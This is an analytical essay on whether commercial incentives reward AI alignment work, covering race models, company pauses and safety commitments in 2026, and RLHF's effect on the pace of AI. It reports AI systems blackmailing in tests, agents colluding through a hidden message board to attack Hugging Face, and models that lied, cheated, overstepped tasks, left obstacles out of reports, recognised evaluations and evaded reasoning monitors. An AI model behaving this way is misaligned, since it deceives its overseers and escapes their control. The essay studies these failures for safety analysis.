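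Training on situations like the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in the broader check, so the score could be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly in this way, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the improved training. Customers who chose a model by its blackmail score would have had little reason to prefer Opus 4.5, so they wouldn't have rewarded the method that worked better.

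The cheap advice data supports the view that the cost of unrewarded alignment can fall. It is weaker evidence of spillover from alignment work that sells, because Anthropic developed it after its own tests revealed the blackmail, not as a by-product of satisfying customers. Publishing such a method also lowers the cost for Anthropic's competitors.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, whereas training on Jose and Stastny's documents did not protect their model.

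Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can teach a model new associations but don't easily override old ones, such as the link between cheating and being bad. This doesn't explain everything, because Anthropic's stories were also meant to override the expectations about AI that models learn from science fiction. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's experiment followed the documents with training in harmlessness, while Jose and Stastny followed theirs with training that rewarded cheating. Most of the training that customers pay for is not meant to teach harmlessness or to reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues report improvements in every production model since Opus 4.5, but they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

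Seven months later, Lindsey was more pessimistic about alignment training at the same company, writing that it "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues show that some carefully designed training carries over, while Lindsey describes what often happens. But a company under pressure to fix a particular complaint is more likely to get the narrow result, which again resembles the chain.

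New failures also keep appearing. A year after the blackmail tests, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. The experiments were designed to find failures, so they don't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

### Cheaper fixes and harder checks

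AI may lower the cost of this work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, including privacy violations. Taking one failure at a time, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models. For all ten, it found fixes that improved benchmark scores without making the models less capable.

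This is the clearest support for the case where the safety tax falls. Each fix reduced performance by about zero, and Claude did much of the work that researchers would otherwise have done. But Claude was training models to do better on particular benchmarks, and Kutasov and colleagues' experience shows that such gains may not extend to other situations. Low-tax fixes for failures that researchers can already measure would still leave teams short of full safety, as in the race where only the last 20 percent is taxed.

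Checking models for hidden problems may be getting harder. Developers often do this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is responding with methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Until those methods are reliable, a more capable model may be a better product but harder to check for hidden goals.

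## What have developers done when safety cost them time or sales?

If all safety work slows a developer down, as in the 2013 model, competition should push companies to cut every kind. In the two-part model, companies should do the safety work that customers reward and cut only the rest. What the leading developers did up to late 2026 fits the two-part model's prediction better. But that prediction doesn't explain some precautions that lost them time or sales and that no customer asked for. The largest of these followed a public accident.

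### What companies chose to research

A company's published research gives a rough idea of what it will pay for. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic and considered how each topic might improve a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. The last column summarises their view of each topic's effect on usefulness.

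| Topic | Papers | Expected effect on products |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback, including RLHF | 31 | Large benefit |
| Interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings) | 19 | Indirect, possibly significant |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual inputs) | 10 | Allows use where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some useful lessons |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Could make products less useful |
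| Honesty | 3 | Large benefit |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current methods) | 2 | Unlikely to help soon |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little, except by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Valuable as agents spread |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Little, except by allowing wider use |

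The largest topic is also the one with the clearest commercial benefit, which fits the second prediction. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the parts of it nearly ready for use. They expected less work on speculative methods such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. Those methods are meant for systems whose work people can't easily check, so customers have little reason to pay for them yet.

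Other topics fit less well. Interpretability had the second-largest number of papers, though most customers never see that research. Anthropic wrote most of them, perhaps because of its own values and history. Honest AI would be very valuable to customers, yet only three papers were about it. Of the 80 papers, 44 are on the four topics that directly benefit products (human feedback, robustness, honesty and interacting systems). The other 36 are on topics where the benefit is indirect, small or negative. If competition had eliminated everything that customers don't reward, there would be almost no papers in this second group.

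The true share of unrewarded research was probably smaller than these numbers, because companies have a reason to keep profitable research secret. Paper counts also don't measure how much anyone spent on the research.

A company may also have a reason not to look for some faults. Delaney and colleagues point out that a developer is more likely to lose a negligence case after an accident if it has demonstrated how its products might be unsafe. It may also prefer evaluations that its own models can pass. These incentives are worse than a lack of reward, because the company can lose money by finding faults.

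Delaney and colleagues expected three topics to remain neglected: model organisms, interacting systems and safety by design. But they said Anthropic might keep studying model organisms against its commercial incentives, and it did, for example in its 2025 experiments on models that learned to cheat.

Delaney and colleagues seem to have been right to worry about interacting AI systems. They had listed collusion among the risks, but none of the 80 papers they reviewed was mainly about interacting systems. DeepMind had done related work that fell outside their search. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they had worked together for months through notes on a message board that staff didn't know about. More research might not have prevented the attack, but companies had published little about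 a danger that someone using a single chatbot would never encounter.

### A pause after an accident

After the attack, OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks, the first time it had done so for safety reasons. When it announced this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that it hadn't said when the largest of them would resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the new precautions to preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. In its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level.

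OpenAI also started using AI models to monitor other models during more of their training and testing. If a monitor detects something worrying, it must alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must pause the run. Forlini reports that the new controls increase the computing power needed for parts of training by an average of 20 percent.

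If the 20 percent applied to an entire training run that would otherwise take ten weeks, the run would take twelve weeks on the same chips. A company three weeks ahead of a rival would lose two thirds of its lead on this one run.

Customers don't pay for any of this directly. In Delaney and colleagues' table, most of it would count as control, a category with no papers in 2024. Neither prediction would lead us to expect OpenAI to do so much unrewarded safety work in the middle of a race.

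However, the company kept working on customer-facing products during the pause, so it lost mainly research time and computing power, not immediate sales. It was also under political pressure. TechSpot notes that little more than a week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had warned AI companies that the Senate might act if they didn't slow down. This resembles Aschenbrenner's argument that governments and the public will force companies to do safety work that customers don't reward. But the pressure came after an attack with an outside victim, who could report it, and a model that quietly hid its goals would not have created such pressure.

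### The faults that stopped a release

OpenAI released the model in early September as GPT-6 Astra. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". To support this claim, OpenAI reported results from a new test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

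This is rewarded alignment, because a business that gives an agent access to its computers cares a lot about whether the agent stays within its task. But GPT-6 Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and customers can't see that difference. OpenAI disclosed it and added monitoring whenever customers used the model with software tools, which OpenAI said took significant computing power. OpenAI also admitted in its safety report on the model, quoted by the AI news site Transformer, that if GPT-6 Astra secretly tried to do worse than it could, OpenAI would "likely be unable to catch it".

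At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

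Customers would probably have noticed much of this. Overeagerness was the most common specific complaint in the reports that Reward Hacking in the Wild collected from programmers, and an overeager model can do more damage the longer it works before anyone checks. Deception is harder to classify, because a customer may never discover that a reassuring report was false. Still, a company that cared only about sales might have made the same decision.

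OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 is good evidence against the first prediction, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model and had strong rivals. But the cancellation cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra was still on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it in mid-November, about two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out.

GPT-6.2 Astra wasn't clearly better aligned than GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model scored about the same on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the scores become less trustworthy as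 models get better at recognising tests. However, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's tests.

Customers could have run into the main faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but they would have had much more trouble detecting most of the faults that OpenAI accepted in GPT-6.2 Astra. The second prediction implies this pattern, but it could also arise because a company can only block a release over faults it can measure. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation before a model like Astra is used more widely inside the company, but a model that recognises evaluations may pass whether or not it is aligned. Hidden faults could then get through even if OpenAI cared about them as much as visible ones.

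The explanations call for different remedies. If customers won't pay for alignment they can't see, someone else has to pay for it or require it. If the problem is measurement, better tests would help even without new incentives. OpenAI has done something about measurement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Few customers will ever read the results, so this is also evidence against the view that companies cut everything that isn't rewarded, though it costs much less than delaying a model.

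The two-part model also assumes that every company does all the alignment work that customers reward. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra casts doubt on that. Many early users found it unstable and bad at communicating, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Ethan Mollick, a professor who is usually patient with new models, called it very unstable and strange.

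But OpenAI had cut the price by 20 percent. In one independent set of tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 at about $4 per task, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 at $26.54. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises professional work, coding, computer use and lower costs, and puts its section on safety and alignment near the end, just before prices. A company can apparently leave some visible faults in a product if it is cheap and capable enough.

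OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Any company would want the public to believe this, so the cancelled October release is better evidence than the statement.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have also changed what they promise to do. OpenAI says in its account of the updated Preparedness Framework that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

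In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its commitment to delay risky models. Its earlier policy ruled out training models above a certain capability level without adequate safeguards. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic now promised a delay only if it believed it was leading the race and thought there was a significant risk of catastrophe.

These promises mostly concern catastrophes that customers wouldn't anticipate, so they are a fairly direct test of the second prediction, and the outcome fits the prediction well. Anthropic's new condition resembles the 2013 model's result for public information, in which the leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger and almost none when the race is nearly tied.

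There is a serious argument for promising to keep safeguards only if rivals keep theirs. Suppose a careful company's system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and its closest rival's would have a 20 percent chance. If the careful company stops and the rival wins, the risk doubles. A conditional promise might also discourage recklessness, since a rival gains less by dropping its safeguards if others will respond by dropping theirs. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and if each follows the least careful, a single lapse can lower standards everywhere.

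How much profit a company can give up also depends on who controls it. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public gives ordinary shareholders almost no control. Fortune reports that a trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board, and that the co-founders control just over half of the votes on almost everything else. Ordinary shareholders would therefore find it hard to stop the company from delaying a release for safety.

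They aren't the only source of pressure. Fortune also reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The company has to pay for these even if it has no new model to sell. So its managers may be free to choose safety over profit in a particular case but unable to keep doing so for long.

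### A customer lost over limits on use

Anthropic has also accepted a commercial loss on principle. It sought assurances that the US military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

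This dispute differs from the other cases because it was about Anthropic's limits on what a customer could do with a working product, not about whether Claude was aligned. A model could follow a general's orders perfectly and still be used for surveillance. The case still shows that a developer will sometimes lose a large customer rather than give up a safeguard, so competition doesn't remove every limit that reduces sales.

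It also shows that buyers can dislike a developer's control over its own models. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Some safety measures, such as correcting a model after release, depend on that ability, so a customer who objects to it may pay more for a product without those measures.

### Asking for common rules

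In the autumn of 2026, leaders of several AI companies asked for rules that would bind all of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

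A wait that applies to every company affects a race differently from one that a single company takes voluntarily. If a company with a three-week lead waits 60 days alone, it ends up more than five weeks behind. If its rival also waits, it keeps its lead and both have more time for safety work.

OpenAI has made similar proposals. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), calls for mandatory national safety requirements and endorses four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. Lehane makes the argument for rewarded alignment, writing that people and institutions won't adopt AI they don't trust and that widespread adoption requires safeguards. But Lehane also says that technical work inside individual companies won't be enough. In a second paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks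 governments for interventions that "shift incentives".

A company that expected customers to reward all its safety work would have little reason to ask for such rules. It would gain customers whenever its rivals neglected safety, and a law that forced them to improve would remove this advantage. The requests therefore suggest that these leaders think some necessary safety work costs more than it earns. Companies in Laufer and colleagues' model have a similar reason to ask for regulation.

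In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their argument that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. They describe OpenAI's own pause as a competitive disadvantage.

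The proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each limit. OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model. Customers hardly reward this quality, and it got worse in both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's choice to start there suggests that it doesn't expect the market to fix the problem.

These public statements are weak evidence of what the leaders really think. A company might want common rules to preserve its lead, or to slow down a rival that was ahead. Rules can also make it harder for new companies to compete, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Lehane says the strictest requirements should apply only to the few companies with the most capable systems. This partly answers the objection, but a small company would still face those requirements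 if it caught up.

Asking for rules is also much easier than following them. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the level at which the first check would apply or what a developer would have to do to pass it. Once those details exist, it will be easier to tell whether the companies support a rule that would have delayed one of their own models.

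## Does profitable alignment work speed up the race?

In the autumn of 2026, several AI companies asked for rules that would slow all of them down. Alignment work that makes products more valuable may instead speed them up. A product that customers trust brings in revenue and investment, which its developer can spend on building more capable systems. Most of the race models discussed so far leave this out because they fix the value of winning in advance and don't include the sources of each team's resources.

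### Profits during the race

Money enters the 2013 model indirectly through a team's capability, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* interprets as the speed at which the team's talent, money and other resources would let it build a transformative system without precautions. If revenue from well-aligned products raises every team's capability by 20 percent, the range of abilities, μ, also grows by 20 percent, and the probability of a safe outcome in the earlier two-team example rises from 25 to 30 percent. The richer race looks safer because skimping on safety now matters less compared with the differences in ability. But the model doesn't represent time, so it leaves out the downside of every team finishing sooner, which is less time for safety research.

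Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, replace the prize with profits that two firms earn throughout the race, as in their model of pacing. A firm that expects its rival's technology to stay where it is will continue as long as

growth rate of profit > risk of disaster,

where both sides refer to the next short period of development. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither will go beyond the point where this condition first fails for two firms that are level.

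The effect of alignment work therefore depends on whether the extra profit requires further development. Suppose a firm earns $10 billion a year, and another month of development would add $1 billion a year but carry a 7 percent risk of disaster. The table applies the condition to three invented cases in which alignment work doubles the firm's profit.

| Effect of alignment work | Profit now | Gain from another month | Growth rate | Does the firm continue? |
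|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $1 billion | 10% | Yes |
| Adds $10 billion at any level of capability | $20 billion | $1 billion | 5% | No |
| Doubles profit at every level | $20 billion | $2 billion | 10% | Yes |
| Adds more to the profit from more capable systems | $20 billion | $3 billion | 15% | Yes, even at twice the risk |

Profitable alignment can make a firm more cautious, as in the second row, because the firm has more to lose. RLHF probably resembles the last row, because a system that follows instructions is worth more if it can do more. In 2022, RLHF improved Anthropic's larger models but lowered the test scores of its small ones.

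RAND, a US research organisation, describes a feedback loop in which capabilities, deployment and reinvestment widen a leader's advantage until its rivals can't catch up. Alignment work that feeds this loop could extend the lead and give the leader more time for safety. But the prospect of a permanent lead also makes coming first more valuable. In Gan's model of three companies, competition shortens the most dangerous stage of development from 69 months under a common rule to 18 months. By Gan's averaged estimates, the contest for commercial leadership accounts for 44 to 65 percent of the extra risk.

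### RLHF and ChatGPT

People disagree about how much RLHF sped up AI. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, partly because harder alignment methods would need the same techniques. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he made a "wild guess" that this work, together with early language model training at OpenAI, brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

Christiano thought the effect was small, for several reasons. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF had added little to sales. Companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. Far fewer people worked on safety than on making AI more capable, so safety work's accidental contribution to capability was probably small.

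Christiano also doubted that holding back useful alignment work would make AI safer. He argued that people would underestimate what AI could do, then invest heavily when they found out, so progress would be slower at first but faster and more abrupt later. He also thought a week lost in 2018 mattered less than a week lost later, because he expected most effective safety work to happen when systems were closer to being dangerous and researchers could study realistic examples of reward hacking and deception.

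The main critic in the comments replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in late 2022. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited RLHF with at least half of that. ChatGPT had also started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, two companies the critic considered less careful than the existing AI labs.

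Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but accepted it as plausible once the critic explained that it was only 2 to 5 percent of all AI investment, broadly defined. But he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money would go more directly towards AGI and the product had drawn in more competitors. If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, these estimates imply that it brought powerful AI forward by half a week to eight weeks.

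Christiano would give RLHF less than half the credit for ChatGPT's impact. ChatGPT was also easy to use, its underlying model was much better than the original GPT-3, and the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come. People would probably have noticed by the release of GPT-4, less than four months after ChatGPT. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF too, so we can't infer from its success what would have happened without the method.

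The participants discussed two natural experiments:

- **Two versions of GPT-3.5.** OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, while another commenter found the newer generation of models much better at dialogue. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate RLHF.
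- **Microsoft's Bing chatbot.** The critic cited outside guesses that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and considered it too badly behaved to be a viable product. One reply was that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since older models trained without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as much.

A better test would start with one model and spend the same amount on training one copy by imitation and another by RLHF. Researchers would then offer the two versions to randomly chosen users and measure who came back, who paid and how often each version did something outrageous. The last measure matters because two models can be equally helpful on average even if one threatens a user every day, and those threats might stop a large company from releasing it.

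This would show how much RLHF improved the product, but not when someone else would have used it. To estimate that, we would need internal records of what other developers were planning in 2022 and what investors intended to spend before ChatGPT appeared. If Google was about to release a similar chatbot, OpenAI's use of RLHF changed the date by only a few months. If Google had no such plans, the critic's estimate is more plausible.

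We would also need to know how much the lost time mattered. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the 18-month stage, when systems are most capable. This supports Christiano's view that early weeks matter less. But the scenario doesn't account for an earlier start giving governments less time to prepare.

### More money and more rivals

ChatGPT brought OpenAI more resources and encouraged other companies to compete. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study these two effects separately. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI.

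In the model, if a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. A firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though each expects to lose by achieving AGI.

UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a rival's disaster would hurt a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it is safe, a disaster costs every firm 100, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The winner then expects to lose 20. A firm that stays out while a rival goes ahead expects to lose 60, but if it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects to lose 40.

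Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also lowers the risk of disaster once AGI arrives, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above that number, it raises the risk. As an invented example, suppose a firm that spends 80 on speed and 20 on safety receives another 20. It spends more on speed in both cases, but with few rivals it might spend 92 on speed and 28 on safety, and with many it might spend 104 and 16.

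The model doesn't depend on where the resources come from, so we can apply it to revenue from alignment work. If the revenue goes to a few established developers, AGI could arrive earlier and be safer. If it also convinces other companies that AI is profitable, new rivals could push the industry past the critical number, and the revenue would then make AGI more dangerous. In this model, the critic's worry about Google and Microsoft is therefore at least as important as the $10 billion.

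It isn't clear which side of the critical number the industry is on. Fudenberg and Koh quote two company leaders who were asked in January 2026 about a pause. Demis Hassabis thought he would support one if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer it. Their answers are consistent with an industry above the critical number, but companies below it could also prefer a slower race in which they keep most of the benefit.

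A company could promise to put a fixed share of its alignment revenue into safety. UChicago Harris reports that a credible commitment to safer, slower development should lead rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, however, when one company adopts the research share that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that binds every company.

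### Do richer developers buy more safety?

The usual reply to worries about revenue is that a richer developer can spend more on safety. If a company will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness or profit for safety, a better product gives it more to sacrifice. A longer lead also gives it more time for safety work.

Gan's formulas show how much depends on where the money goes. Suppose a company has k times as much computing power throughout the dangerous stage and divides it as before. That stage lasts T months, where

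2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1)/√k.

T falls from 18 months to 17 with 20 percent more computing power, and to about 14 with twice as much. In Gan's baseline, safety knowledge grows with the share of computing power used for safety, not the amount, so the extra computing power doesn't help the company learn faster, and the shorter T leaves it less time to learn.

If the company puts all of an extra 20 percent into safety, the stage still lasts 18 months, but safety's share rises from 5 to about 21 percent. Safety knowledge then grows about 52 percent faster. By month 15, when capability is halfway through the stage, the danger is about half what it would otherwise be.

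Companies don't seem to spend most of their extra resources this way. According to Gan's paper on computing power, which draws on Anthropic's filing to go public, serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of the company's spending on computing in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Some of that was safety work, but the estimate that about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing power went to safety suggests that most of it was not.

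These figures also weaken the more hopeful argument that selling AI slows research by using up chips. Anthropic describes its computing power as a single pool and says that demand has historically exceeded supply, so in the short term a chip that serves customers can't be used for research. But customers are using a falling share of that pool, and their payments help the company buy more chips.

The amount a company promises to spend on safety can also become a smaller share of its resources as it grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to align superintelligent AI over the next four years. If its computing power doubled every year, the amount pledged would equal about 1 percent of its total after four years.

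Some economic models predict that societies spend a larger share of their resources on safety as they become richer, because extra consumption adds less to people's lives while survival remains valuable. This reasoning applies less to AI companies, because a company can always use more money to compete and bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

Who persuades the company to spend more also matters. Its safety researchers might bargain for whatever reduces the most risk at a given cost. Regulators, investors or the public may have different worries, which the company could satisfy with expensive precautions that do little about hidden goals.

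### Fewer failures but larger ones

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give a more radical reason to worry about successful safety work. They assume that a major AI failure is bound to happen, and that it will do more damage if AI has become more powerful by then. Safety measures would then increase the expected damage, because they postpone the failure and give AI more time to become powerful.

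We can test this with an invented example. Suppose AI passes through five generations and is then permanently safe. A failure in the first generation does 1 unit of damage, and a failure in each later generation does ten times as much as one in the generation before. Development ends at the first failure, whenever it happens.

| Chance of failure in each generation | Chance of any failure | Expected damage |
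|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 390 |
| 25% | 76% | 910 |
| 10% | 41% | 740 |
| 5% | 23% | 460 |
| 1% | 5% | 110 |

Halving the chance of failure from 50 to 25 percent more than doubles the expected damage, as the argument predicts. But further safety improvements eventually reduce the damage, and once the chance of failure falls below about 4 percent, the expected damage is lower than it was at the start. The damage can fall because the example drops the assumption that failure is certain. If development continued until something went wrong, every postponement of failure would increase the damage.

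The argument therefore depends mostly on whether developers can ever become safe enough. Cappelen and colleagues doubt they can, because safety requires precision and relies on fallible people and institutions, while a powerful system can do enormous damage by accident. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't show that a failure large enough to justify the conclusion is inevitable.

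The example also assumes that nobody learns from a failure and tries again. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training, added monitoring and then carried on. If small accidents lead to precautions like these, preventing the accidents makes the precautions less likely. This is a particular problem for rewarded alignment, which removes the faults that customers notice and leaves hidden ones in place. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again to each later attempt, but that isn't true if an earlier accident has made the next failure much less likely.

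Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, which is far worse than the faults customers pay to fix. Fixing a chatbot's mistakes would therefore not directly postpone such a failure. It could still contribute to one by making AI look safe, which they suggest would attract funding and hasten dangerous systems. The strength of this argument depends on how much sooner the extra investment would bring those systems. For RLHF, the difference may have been a matter of weeks.

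### Trade secrets

A company gains a larger advantage by keeping a profitable alignment method secret than by sharing it. Suppose again that a company has a three-week lead and a four-week safety programme, and that the method saves two weeks of work.

- If the leader discovers the method and keeps it secret, its lead grows to five weeks and it can complete the programme.
- If the rival discovers it and keeps it secret, the lead falls to one week and the leader can complete only a quarter of the programme.
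- If whoever discovers the method shares it, the lead remains three weeks and the leader can complete three quarters.

If each company is equally likely to make the discovery, the leader completes 62.5 percent of the programme on average under secrecy and 75 percent under sharing. The average is lower under secrecy because a five-week lead is longer than the leader needs. If the programme took six weeks, the averages would be the same. Either way, the company that makes the discovery does better by keeping it secret.

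The calculation also omits the method's effect on safety. If the method makes systems less likely to cause a disaster, keeping it secret leaves everyone exposed to the systems rivals build without it. A company loses little by publishing a safety technique that no customer will pay for, so it is most likely to keep secret the methods that improve both safety and sales.

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of how they used RLHF, which helped competitors make their models better behaved and also more attractive as products. Sharing such a method can therefore make more models safer while also intensifying competition. Occasionally, sharing can weaken competition instead, if a leader reveals enough of its discoveries to persuade a laggard that there is no point in racing.

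Sharing capability findings would slow the race most if companies shared all of them. In Gan's model, companies that publish every finding immediately slow to the pace they would choose jointly, because none can get ahead and each bears the full risk that its own research adds. Real companies keep some research private and publish the rest after a delay. Published findings also reach foreign rivals.

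*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, finds that firms may race until disaster if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. A company could let inspectors confirm that it had stopped training more powerful systems while still keeping its training methods secret.

Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to transparent safety research. Publishing an alignment method would let competitors use it sooner, but it would also remove part of the commercial advantage that gives companies a reason to develop such methods.
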